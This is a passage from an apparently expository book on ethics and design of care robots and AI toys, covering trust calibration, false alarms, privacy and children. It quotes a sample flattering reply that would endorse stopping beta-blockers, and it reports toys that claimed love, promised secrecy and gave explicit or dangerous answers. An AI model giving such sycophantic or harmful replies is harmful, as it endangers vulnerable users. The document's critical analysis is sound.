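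On balance, she should probably keep the robot cat, on some conditions. Nobody should tell her that it is alive. If she asks whether it is real, the carer should answer truthfully and gently, perhaps "It's a robot cat. It's lovely and soft, isn't it?" If she doesn't ask, the carer need not correct her. Letting a false belief stand is still bad, but less bad than lying to her or taking away something that calms her. The home must also not count the cat as company when it decides how often someone sits with her. The Sparrows' worry about people settling for imitations applies most to the home, because its staff know the cat isn't real company and it could save money by treating the cat as if it were.

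### Three replies to one distressed person

A 79-year-old widow tells her companion robot that she has been miserable since her husband died. She thinks her beta-blockers are to blame and says she is going to stop taking them tonight. Beta-blockers slow the heart, and stopping them suddenly can cause chest pain or a heart attack in someone with heart disease. They can also cause tiredness, so she may be partly right that they are making her feel worse.

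| Manner | Reply |
|---|---|
| Warm and false | "You poor thing. You know your own body, and if those tablets are making you sad, stopping them is the right thing to do. I'll always be here for you." |
| Cold and true | "That is incorrect. Do not stop beta-blockers suddenly. It can cause a heart attack. Contact your doctor." |
| Warm and true | "That sounds like a very hard evening. It's safer to keep taking the tablets for now, because stopping them suddenly can be dangerous for your heart. They might be making you tired, and your pharmacist can talk that through with you tomorrow. Would you like to ring your sister tonight?" |

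The results of Ibrahim and colleagues give reason to fear a reply like the first one, because her message combines sadness with a false belief. The reply's last sentence is also untrue, because the company could end the service next year. That sentence encourages her to bring her troubles to the robot instead of to someone who knew her husband.

The cold reply would get full marks for accuracy, but it might not persuade her to keep taking her tablets. It doesn't address anything she said about her husband, and its orders could make her more determined to stop, because controlling language often provokes resistance.

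The warm and true reply responds to her unhappiness without agreeing with her conclusion or claiming that the robot is sad too. It gives her the reason, acknowledges what she may be right about, and points her towards two people. If she says she would rather go to bed, the robot says goodnight. If she had said she no longer wanted to live, suggesting she ring her sister would not be enough, and the robot should help her reach a person straight away.

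Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of kind disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy. Designers don't have to wait for that to be settled before handling predictable questions, such as whether to stop a medicine. A pharmacist can write the reply in advance, and the robot can say it in a gentle voice.

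## Matching trust to reliability

A widow whose care robot gives her advice about her beta-blockers can't tell from its gentle voice whether a pharmacist wrote the advice or a language model made it up. She will eventually act on a mistake if she believes everything the robot tells her, but if she dismisses it all, she will ignore a warning that could save her from a heart attack. She needs calibrated trust, which means trusting the robot according to how reliable it is at the task in hand.

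Makers have a reason to maximize trust, because people buy and keep machines they trust. But a friendly face can raise trust without making the robot better at reading a medicine label.

### Trust and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines comes from research on pilots, ship crews and factory operators. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust differs from reliance, which is the act of depending on the agent. Someone may distrust a robot but rely on it anyway because nobody else is there to help.

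People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that its navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how finely trust varies with the machine's performance. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular time or the machine as a whole.

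Suppose a robot finds its owner's glasses 95% of the time and reads medicine labels correctly 70% of the time. It understands 90% of her requests in a quiet room but only half when the television is on. If she thinks of the robot as "pretty good", she will trust it too much with labels and perhaps too little with glasses. If her trust has high functional specificity, she lets the robot look for the glasses and reads the labels herself. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, she turns off the television before asking for anything important.

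People decide how much to trust a machine using three kinds of information: what it has done so far (performance), how it works (process) and why somebody built it (purpose). Lee and See link purpose to benevolence, the belief that the other party means well. With a care robot, people also have to believe this of the company behind it, whose purpose may include selling subscriptions.

### Which kinds of trust a robot can earn

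A good record is only part of what people mean by trust, especially in care. *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?* (Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López, 2025) distinguishes rational, motivational, and personal or intimate levels of trust. Roughly, a man has rational trust in a new aide if he expects her to wash him competently because her agency trains its staff. If he trusts her motives, he also believes that she wants him to be comfortable. After three years he may trust her intimately and let her see fear that he would hide from anyone else.

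Llorca Albareda and colleagues argue that robots can be trustworthy at the rational level and at a "thin" motivational level, but that people cannot have an intimate relationship with one. A thin motive might mean that the robot's programming reliably serves the person's goals without any concern for the person. Some care, particularly of highly dependent people, requires intimate trust. They conclude that robots can still be useful in care, and that trust should be assessed for the whole team of humans and robots.

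Other philosophers think even this grants robots too much. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* argues that robots seem to lack the properties needed to be either trustworthy or untrustworthy, although people treat them as if they had them. It concludes that people should not trust social robots for now, because robots could cause harm for which nobody is clearly responsible. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting Social Robots*, allows a kind of trust, but says it must rest on an independent judgement of the product's reliability. She thinks the robot's social façade makes it easier to trust but could also undermine that trust.

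All three positions imply that a robot's charm is poor evidence of its reliability. They differ more over loyalty, where the team view seems the most useful because a robot's loyalty depends on the people who can change its settings. But the team view has its own risk, since a resident who trusts his nurse may also trust any machine she brings in, even if she knows no more about it than he does.

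### People who followed faulty robots

The best-known experiment in a home took place in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people aged 19 to 60, one at a time, to a supposed lunch at a friend's home. The friend was out, and a robot received them. It worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out a selection incorrectly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

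The robot then asked the visitor to do four odd things: throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied.

Visitors who had the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants complied. This is presumably the share of all 160 requests (143), because 89.4% of the 40 participants is not a whole number. Whether an action could be undone significantly affected people's willingness.

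In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the same researchers sorted the visitors' explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 said, in effect, that they had simply followed instructions. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally behave this way, and others may have had the same thought without writing it down. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

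In Lee and See's terms, the faults lowered trust but not reliance. "Overtrust" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the result, since people may have complied as much out of obedience or politeness as out of trust. The result is still worrying for care robots, because owners who say in a survey that they are sceptical of their robot might still follow a bad instruction from it. A small student replication at Carnegie Mellon University, *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, also found similar compliance with correct and faulty robots, though people hesitated more when the robot was faulty.

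Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech tested people's trust in a robot when more appeared to be at stake. According to the university's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, and had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead them to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In some runs it went into the wrong room and circled twice, and in several it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

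Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. All of them followed its directions, even if it had performed badly earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

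In the group's earlier computer simulations, people did not trust a robot that made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people more willing to hand over responsibility. But there was smoke in the hallway and a purpose-built guide might know about a fire, so following the robot to the back exit was not obviously foolish, though following its directions to the dark room is harder to excuse. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* treats the share of people who follow the robot as a measure of trust, although that share also includes people who are only making a sensible guess.

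A more recent experiment is closer to everyday care. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people an online video of a Furhat robot reminding a user at four o'clock to take medication that the user remembered was due at five. When asked to put themselves in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time.

One version of the robot only repeated the time. Another explained the discrepancy from its records, which mentioned a family account. The explanation changed what people believed had happened but had no significant effect on which time they chose. Half of those who saw the robot only repeat the time blamed the user, for example for misremembering, compared with 22% of those who got the explanation. Among those who got the explanation, 35% thought somebody else had altered the information, compared with 5% of those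 who didn't.

Choosing the robot's time can be reasonable, because people do forget and an hour rarely matters. But people often followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference, which is troubling. So an explanation that made the user suspicious would not necessarily have protected her if somebody had changed the schedule.

None of these experiments tested frail older people or people with dementia, and none of the robots used a language model. The participants in the video study had an average age of 41. Lee and See report that people with less confidence in their own ability rely more on automation, so a woman who has begun to doubt her memory might defer to a robot more than these participants did. A language model adds another difficulty because it can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and training it to be warm can make wrong answers more common.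 (Children's tendency to go along with robots raises separate problems.)

### An alarm that is usually false

People can also trust a robot too little, and false alarms are a common reason. Suppose an 84-year-old woman has a robot that detects 95% of her falls and messages her daughter. She falls once in 180 days. The robot also raises a false alarm every ten days, perhaps because she drops heavily into an armchair. (All these figures are illustrative.)

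Over 180 days, the daughter can expect 0.95 real alarms and 18 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 18) = 0.050, or 5%

A maker can truthfully advertise that its robot catches 95% of falls, while the user's daughter finds that 19 out of 20 alarms from the same robot are false. Falls are so much rarer than ordinary days that even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than real ones.

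Halving the false alarms to nine raises the chance that an alarm is real only to 0.95 ÷ 9.95, or 9.5%. That assumes the engineers improved the detector. If they merely made it less sensitive, so that it demands a harder thump before it reacts, it will also miss more falls. Suppose it now catches 85%:

0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 9) = 0.086, or 8.6%

Across 1,000 such homes, with about 2,030 falls a year, missed falls would rise from about 101 to 304. Families would get 18,250 fewer false alarms, or about 90 fewer for each additional missed fall.

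Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the daughter responds promptly. If she is so tired of false alarms that she does so for only 60% of messages, the original detector gets her mother prompt help in 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of falls. The less sensitive detector does better if fewer false alarms lead her to respond promptly to more than 67% of messages, because 0.85 × 0.67 is also about 57%. To choose the setting, a team therefore needs to know how people respond after some months of alarms, as well as how accurate the detector is in the laboratory.

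Checking with the mother first may work better than changing the sensitivity. The robot asks if she is all right and contacts her daughter unless she says yes within 30 seconds. If this cancels nine in ten false alarms but also one in twenty real ones, the results are:

| Arrangement | False alarms in 180 days | Falls that reach the daughter | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 18 | 95% | 5% |
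| Improved detector | 9 | 95% | 9.5% |
| Less sensitive detector | 9 | 85% | 8.6% |
| Original detector that asks first | 1.8 | 90% | 33% |

Asking first is a poor choice for someone with dementia who may say she is all right while still on the floor. It also means the robot speaks to her after every suspected fall, which could become a nuisance.

With calibrated trust, the daughter would still phone her mother after an alarm with a 5% chance of being real, because the call takes a minute and her mother may be on the floor. A 5% chance of a fall is a much weaker reason to send an ambulance. She can trust the robot's silence more than its alarms, since an undetected fall would happen only about once in 3,600 days.

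Lee and See review two findings that suggest how such a system loses people's trust. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, so a daughter may put up with alarms that always come from the armchair but give up on ones she can't explain. People also complied more with more urgent warnings, even when many were false. A designer could therefore get the daughter to respond by making the messages more frightening, but she would get 18 of them every six months, and they would be no more accurate.

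### Helping people judge the robot

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Stating uncertainty is the most direct way to do this. A robot that saw someone open a packet of tablets should say, "I saw you open the packet, but I didn't see you take the tablet." If it gives a confidence figure, someone must have checked that, for example, about 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. In one experiment Lee and See describe, people gave reliable sources more weight when each source's brightness on the screen showed how reliable it was.

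Wang and colleagues' results suggest that information alone may not be enough. If the time of a dose has changed and the user disputes it, the robot could decline to recommend either time until she or a carer has checked the prescription. The robot would then be acting on the uncertainty instead of leaving her to work out what an unexpected edit implies.

A robot can refuse an unsafe command without losing people's trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people read short scenarios in which someone gave a robot such a command. They rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 out of 7 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused out of concern about harm, and 6.20 when it suggested a safer alternative. But they were rating written stories, and the visitors in Salem and colleagues' study showed that ratings can reveal little about behaviour.

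When a robot shows what it intends to do before it moves, people can correct it more easily during shared control, and they also learn how far to trust it. If a robot says "I'm getting the blue cup" and waits a moment before it reaches, its owner learns over time which requests it tends to misunderstand. Knowing this is more useful than having a general impression that the robot is clever.

Appearance is more contested. Sharmita Dey, a roboticist at ETH Zurich, says in Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* that people would interact better with robots that look more like humans. She also says that trust emerges from a history of interactions, which would make appearance less important as that history grows. But IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports that people tend to see a motionless robot's error as mechanical, while they judge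 the same error from an expressive robot more as they would a person's social offence.

In earlier work by Salem's group, a humanoid also seemed more human and more likeable when it sometimes made inappropriate gestures, even though these mistakes made it less predictable. Both findings are reasons not to use a lively manner to signal competence. A plain body like Stretch's also raises fewer expectations.

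Trying the robot on low-risk tasks gives a person a record to judge it by. It might fetch tissues and an empty cup for two weeks before anyone asks it for hot tea. The trial should include conditions that make the robot fail, such as a dark hallway or a noisy television, because first impressions last. Lee and See report that early unreliability keeps trust low even after a system improves, while trust that starts high holds up better when performance declines. A salesman's flawless demonstration could therefore leave the owner trusting the robot long after it has begun to fail.

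Seeing failures may not be enough either, as the Georgia Tech volunteers showed. Owners and carers should also practise refusing the robot and doing the task another way. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which people who took back a monitoring task for ten minutes became much better at noticing later failures of the automation. A carer who counts the tablets by hand every Friday might similarly notice when the robot's count is wrong.

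### After a mistake

According to Lee and See's review, people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, and they can regain trust in a system with a consistent fault once they learn how to work around it. This suggests that a useful apology would explain what went wrong and what to do about it. "I'm sorry, I'll try harder" is of little use to someone who has just received the wrong tablets. The robot could say, "I brought the wrong packet because I misread the label. Please don't take anything from it. I won't fetch medicine again until Anna has checked me." This admits the error without claiming to feel guilty, and it limits the loss of trust to the task that went wrong.

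The timing of an apology may matter as well. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had a robot make a mistake in a virtual office building and then try to regain people's trust during a simulated evacuation. An apology, a promise to do better or an additional reason to trust the robot could each work when it asked people to follow it again, but none worked immediately after the mistake.

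That finding could easily be misused, because a well-timed apology might restore people's trust in a robot that is as unreliable as before. Participants in Kannan and colleagues' study gave their highest ratings to a robot that made two mistakes and then got something right, apparently because they thought it was improving. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, and the robot wasn't learning, because a person was controlling it from about 30 feet away.

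Sometimes the loss of trust is justified and an apology should not reverse it. Suppose the daughter was 90% sure that the fall detector worked as advertised, catching 95% of falls, and thought there was a 10% chance that it caught only half in her mother's flat. Then her mother falls in the bathroom and the robot misses it. A working detector misses 5% of falls and a poor one 50%, so the chance that this one is poor becomes:

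(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.050 ÷ 0.095 = 0.53

After one miss, the detector is slightly more likely than not to work badly in that flat. The daughter needs somebody to stage falls in the bathroom, with the door shut and the shower running, and tell her how many it caught. Until then, she should go back to phoning her mother every evening.

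## Limiting what the robot records and who can see it

A daughter who no longer trusts her mother's fall detector may consider putting a camera in the bathroom. The camera would probably catch more falls, but it would also film her mother undressed every day, and the recordings might end up with the robot's maker or anyone who got into the account.

A care robot has to sense people to help them, but it doesn't have to store everything it senses or send everything it stores to somebody else. Most useful privacy decisions are about what it stores and sends.

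### One day of data

This is an ordinary Monday for Arthur, the invented 81-year-old with heart failure whose son bought him a robot. At eight the robot offers him his water tablet and logs that he took it. His bathroom scales send it his weight. At ten a visiting nurse checks his legs for swelling and complains about her manager. Sheila from next door comes for tea and talks about her divorce. In the evening Arthur tells the robot that he might leave some money to the bowls club, and during the night it records four trips to the toilet.

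A home robot's cameras can produce far more data than the robot needs to keep. 1X's product page *NEO* lists two 8.85-megapixel cameras running at 90 frames a second, or about 1.6 billion pixels a second at full rate (2 × 8.85 million × 90). A robot can reduce each image to a short description, such as "person standing, two metres ahead", and discard the picture at once, which avoids storing images of private items such as pill packets and post left on the table.

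Sound is harder to limit. In 1X's launch announcement, Jang and colleagues write that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it and responds only when appropriate. To do this, a robot has to process speech meant for other people, so its silence doesn't show that the microphones are off. NEO also remembers earlier conversations. A similar memory would help Arthur pick up yesterday's crossword, but it would also hold his remark about the bowls club.

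Some data leaves the home because processing it requires a larger computer. According to Smartmania, NEO occasionally sends sensor data to 1X's servers while working on its own, and 1X says it does not store the data there. Other data leaves because a relative wants to see it. The NEO app lets an owner monitor the robot, and an owner with a headset can control it from anywhere in the world.

In Arthur's flat, the owner would be his son, who could find out about the bowls club and start an argument over the will. Someone who already thinks Arthur belongs in a care home could present his trips to the toilet as evidence that he isn't coping, even though they may mean little. The nurse never bought a robot, but an employer could use her grumbling against her.

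### NEO's remote operators

NEO works autonomously by default. For a chore it can't do on its own, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot remotely.

The Expert is a 1X employee in the United States. According to Smartmania, the owner chooses the time of the session and approves the connection by voice or phone. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while the Expert is connected. The Expert sees the home from about adult eye height and can also hear it, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and let owners mark rooms the robot may not enter.

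These protections are sensible for a healthy owner who wants the laundry done, but they fit care less well. Blurring Arthur's face leaves the hospital letter on his table readable. If he bars the robot from the bathroom, it can't help him there, so he would have to give up his privacy to get that help. Coloured lights don't help someone who can't see them or has forgotten what they mean. The most important problem is that the owner gives the approval, and the owner may not be the person receiving care. A son could schedule a session from his office and let a stranger see into his father's living room. A buyer should find out whether the lights also change when the son is looking.

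The sessions also produce training data. According to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, puts recordings of operators correcting a failed task at the top of what he calls a data pyramid, and he expects that remote operation will never disappear entirely.

Accounts differ on how freely an owner can refuse. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a statement from 1X that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that the company neither sells the data nor uses it to build a profile of the user. But Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that early buyers would have to agree to let employees see inside their homes, and The Jerusalem Post linked that agreement to collecting training data. The accounts may describe two separate permissions, one for the live session and one for later use of the recording.

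Børnich treats privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO works better the more data its owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. A person who can't reach her own cupboards has much more to lose by withholding data than someone who merely dislikes folding towels, so she is less free to choose.

The documents 1X published in the week of the launch commit it to little of this. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, covers contact details, payments and use of the website, but does not mention video or sound from a robot. It sets no fixed period for keeping data. It lets 1X pass personal information to a company that buys 1X, and to the authorities when 1X believes in good faith that the law or a lawful request calls for it. Under 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025), published a day later, anyone who places a pre-order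 confirms that they have read the policy and consent to it. The terms also describe product information on the site as a general illustration, not a warranty. Buyers must later accept separate terms of sale, which may be stricter.

Journalists have seen a person in a headset drive NEO. But 1X's own statements are the only evidence that the system blurs parts of the operator's view, keeps the robot out of forbidden rooms and stores nothing on its servers. An outsider could test these claims by recording the robot's network traffic while it is idle, looking at the operator's view of a room with a person and a prescription in it, and asking the operator to try to drive the robot into a forbidden bedroom.

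TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who fears that police with a warrant could make an operator search a home through the robot. This is speculation, but it would be much simpler for police to ask the company for recordings it already holds. The only sure defence against that is for the company not to have them.

### Reporting on patients and carers

The ACCOMPANY focus groups discussed Marie, a woman with leg ulcers who isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves. Her robot could reveal this to the nurse. *Care, monitoring, and companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) analysed what the groups thought of robots that share such information.

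The older people were the most willing to accept monitoring. Jenkins and Draper found this surprising, since it is their privacy at stake. One saw little use in a robot that didn't share its findings with the nurse. Others called monitoring unethical or "Big Brotherish". Most participants came from the project's user panels, and some had taken part in its earlier studies, so they may have been more at ease with robots than other people their age. Focus groups also can't measure how common a view is.

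How the nurse finds out also matters. A professional carer suggested that Marie and the nurse go through a printout together, which would be less invasive than having the robot announce that it had told Marie three times to get up and she still hadn't. Marie could then explain that her leg hurt that day.

Sharing data with relatives is more awkward. Confidentiality is a reason to send health data only to the healthcare team. But a daughter who used to write down her mother's blood pressure would then know less than before the robot came, and Jenkins and Draper worry that relatives who feel displaced will resent the robot and do less. A single privacy setting for "family" would also be too vague, since some participants thought that Louis's sons, but not his daughters-in-law, should make decisions about him, even though the daughters-in-law helped to look after him.

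Louis also plays poker online through his robot, and his relatives want to stop him. Some professional carers suspected that such relatives might be protecting their inheritance, while some older participants thought the family had a fair interest because children have to deal with the debts. Jenkins and Draper would put a relative's interest in avoiding debt above an older person's interest in gambling for fun. That might justify warning the family about a large debt, but it doesn't justify sending them a record of every bet.

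Carers can also become targets of the robot's monitoring. One professional said that the robot could be "programmed at all times to turn against me". Jenkins and Draper accept that robots could help detect neglect and abuse, and they think it legitimate to police care for this purpose. But they warn that an older person who knows the robot is checking up on her carer may lose faith in the carer. Many cases fall between abuse and a missed blood pressure reading, and people can honestly disagree about them. For example, a carer who lets a dying man have a whisky might look negligent in the robot's log.

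### What people tell a robot that reports

If Marie knows that the robot passes information to her nurse, she can stop confiding in it or leave it in the kitchen. Jenkins and Draper point out that companionship may lose its psychological and social benefits if the person can't trust the robot to keep things from the care team.

The nurse may also learn less if the robot reports everything it hears. Suppose 100 people have dizzy spells, and 40 of them would tell a robot that kept this private. If that robot persuaded 15 of the 40 to tell their nurse, a robot that reports everything would inform her about more people only if at least 16 of the 40 still confided in it. These figures are illustrative, but a trial could produce real ones by comparing homes where the robot reports with homes where it doesn't.

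Jenkins and Draper conclude that a robot should prioritize promoting safety over companionship, partly because the evidence for companion robots is weak. They also accept limits on a person's autonomy now if these protect it in the longer term. Putting safety first is reasonable for a fall or a dangerous blood pressure reading. It works less well for things the nurse can learn only if the person chooses to mention them, because people may be less safe if they keep such things to themselves for fear that the robot will report them.

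They concede that if monitoring is the main benefit, it is unclear what a robot adds to other assistive technology. That suggests a simple arrangement: the bathroom scales send readings to the nurse, and the companion robot reports only emergencies. If one machine has to do both jobs, it should say what it will pass on before anyone confides in it, for example, "If you tell me you've fallen, I'll ring Sheila. I won't pass on anything else you say."

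### Consent after the first day

ElliQ's code requires explicit and specific permission from the user. A buyer who accepts a privacy policy while paying a deposit, by contrast, consents once to everything, possibly on someone else's behalf. According to Berlinger and colleagues, ElliQ's makers discussed whether a carer who pays for the robot should have a claim on the data, and this led them to the principle of user control.

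Specific permission means that Arthur can let the robot send the nurse his weight every Monday but not what he eats. Jenkins and Draper suggest that people decide in advance what happens to their information and revisit the decision at intervals. Asking Arthur before every message would soon annoy him. It is probably enough to ask every three months and whenever the recipient or the purpose changes. Someone should ask him while his son is out of the room.

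At 87, with advanced dementia, Arthur can no longer consider such a question. His earlier answers are still evidence of what he wanted, but his consent to sharing his weight doesn't cover a camera in the bathroom. The person responsible for his care could continue the sharing that still helps him, but should need an independent reviewer's approval to add more. Use of his data for training should stop, because it does little for him and he can't withdraw from it. If he hangs a tea towel over the camera, the robot should treat that as a refusal.

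Arthur's permission to record doesn't cover his guest, Sheila. She needs to know about the robot before she starts talking about her divorce, and a camera shutter she can close herself is better than a setting in someone else's app. ElliQ's code has the robot avoid medical details in front of guests. To do that, the robot has to detect when a guest is present, but it doesn't have to store the guest's voice.

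The nurse has even less choice, since she could lose her job if she refuses to enter the flat. Her employer should agree the recording terms with her before the first visit, and the cameras should be off during washing and dressing. If there is reason to suspect abuse, whoever is responsible for protecting the patient may have to authorise recording without telling the suspected carer. The relative who dislikes the nurse should not make that decision, and whoever does should set an end date for the recording.

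Emergencies need their own rule, agreed beforehand. If Arthur falls and doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the robot could send Sheila the time and the room, and start an audio call so she can talk to him. It would send a picture only if he still didn't respond. Afterwards, the robot would tell Arthur who heard or saw him and return to its previous settings, so that one emergency doesn't leave the camera on permanently.

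### Leaks

Consent does little to protect people if those who receive their data can't keep it private. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes to train its software. The testers had agreed to the data collection. Smartmania reports that contract workers in Venezuela who labelled objects in the pictures shared some of the pictures in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the company that arranged the labelling both said that sharing the pictures broke their contracts.

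In January 2026 the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the web portal of Bondu, which makes AI toys, and read about 50,000 conversations between children and their toys. Bondu closed the portal and reopened it with proper login checks.

The labellers had legitimate access to the photographs, and Bondu's portal let strangers in, so nobody had to break encryption in either case. According to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, 1X says it encrypts customer data, restricts access and lets users review what they share. These are good measures, but a worker with permission to view a picture can still photograph the screen. Deleting data early protects people from both kinds of failure, but it has to happen before training, because erasing a clip later doesn't by itself remove what a model has learned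 from it.

Makers can also separate the data they need for repairs from the data that reveals how someone lives. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* lists faults, falls and hours of use among the performance data the company collects from its four-legged robot. That data excludes images, sound and detailed three-dimensional scans unless the customer chooses to send them. However, customers with one version of the robot cannot turn off collection of the performance data.

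The table below applies the same approach to Arthur's robot while he can still decide for himself. The retention periods are suggestions. If a maker can't fill in the row for a type of data, its robot shouldn't collect that data.

| Data | Purpose | Recipient | Retention | Who may switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images while moving | Avoiding people and furniture | Nobody outside the robot | Seconds | Arthur or any visitor, by closing the shutter, which also stops the robot moving |
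| Sound not addressed to the robot | Noticing when someone speaks to it | Nobody outside the robot | Seconds | Arthur or any visitor, with a switch on the robot |
| Conversation log | Continuing earlier conversations | Arthur | One week, unless he saves something | Arthur |
| Doses offered and taken | Preventing a double dose | Arthur, and the nurse if he agrees | Until his next medication review | Arthur |
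| Daily weight | Noticing fluid building up | Arthur, and the nurse if he agrees | Three months | Arthur |
| Fall alert with time and room | Getting help | Sheila | One month | Arthur |
| Live video and sound for a remote operator | Completing one task | The named operator | None after the session | Arthur or anyone else in the room |
| Clips for training | Improving the robot | The maker, after Arthur has watched the clip and everyone in it has agreed | One year at most | Arthur or anyone in the clip |
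| Faults and battery condition | Repairs and safety recalls | The maker | One year | Arthur, after a warning that he may miss a recall |
| Record of who looked at what | Detecting misuse | Arthur and an independent adviser he chooses | One year | Nobody |

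## Designing for children

Unlike Arthur, who can decide which of his robot's records his nurse may see, a four-year-old needs her parents to make that kind of decision for her. Their authority over her should shrink as she grows up. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child refers to a child's "evolving capacities". Parents guide her in using her rights, and she takes over as she becomes able to.

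If a hypothetical child, Maya, tells her talking bear at age four that her babysitter locks her in the bathroom, her parents need to know, but they have no good reason to read what she tells it at eleven about a crush. A privacy setting that they chose when the bear arrived would apply equally to both remarks.

A small child is also still working out what is alive. Magical thinking is normal and healthy at five and under, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). Maya decides what her ordinary teddy says, but a company's software decides what an AI toy says, and she has little experience to judge it by. Arthur can compare a robot with the friends he has had over eighty years, whereas Maya may be learning from an AI bear what a friend does. If the bear never asks for a turn or gets bored, other four-year-olds could disappoint her.

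### Children who go along with robots

The best-known evidence that children defer to robots comes from *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), which adapted a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants had the easy task of saying which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Three small humanoid robots answered aloud first, and in some rounds all three gave the same wrong answer.

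In a line-judging task, children aged seven to nine got 87% of answers right when they were alone and 75% when they were with robots that gave wrong answers. Of the children's wrong answers with the robots, 74% matched the robots' answer. Some of those matches would have happened by chance, since there were only two wrong lines to choose from, but the drop in accuracy is hard to explain without the robots' influence. Adults resisted the robots, although they went along with a group of people who gave wrong answers.

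This is consistent with the experiments in which adults obeyed faulty robots. The adults here could see the right answer, while the volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway could not see which exit was safe. The children could see the right answer too, but some gave it up anyway. Maya would normally face one toy instead of three robots that agree, so the effect at home could be weaker. It could also be stronger if she has loved the toy for a year.

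Children also confide in robots. Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues (2022), at the University of Cambridge, had a small humanoid robot ask 28 children aged eight to 13 about their wellbeing, and some told it things they had not disclosed in the usual questionnaires. That could help a psychologist find a child who is unhappy. But when a child confides in a robot toy in their bedroom, the toy company gets information that the child's parents don't have.

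Another Cambridge team watched children under six play with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, and reported in 2026 that it often misread their feelings. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it replied with a reminder to keep to its guidelines. Makers who remove false affection from a toy therefore still need to give it a kind reply.

All of these studies were short, and none can show how a child who grows up with such a toy will get on with other people.

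### What testers found in November 2026

Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, was one of two American groups that published tests of AI toys before Christmas 2026. It put more than 600 prompts to five toys: Grem, Lovi, Meemo Bear, BubblePal Panda and Tavlshero's AI Puppy. *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that all five claimed to love the user, and some suggested that they were more entertaining than real friends or school.

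Sherry Turkle of MIT, who studies people's relationships with technology, thinks chatbots should never speak in the first person. In TechRadar's *‘This use of the first person in chatbots has got to go’*, she asks why anyone would want "a nonexistent thing" to tell a child it loves her. Her rule is too strict for a toy that tells stories, because a fox in a story has to be able to say "I'm hungry". It makes more sense to apply the rule only to what the toy says about itself.

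Common Sense Media's testers also found toys that promised to keep secrets. The promise is false if a parent can read the conversation in an app. It is also dangerous, because people who abuse children often ask them to keep secrets, and adults try to teach children to tell someone when that happens.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven toys. The table combines details from Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) and KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*.

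| Toy | What PIRG reported |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and instructions for lighting a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit answers for the second year running, and places to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags |
| Ebloma ILY Yeti | Mostly avoided mature content, but suggested where to find dangerous objects |
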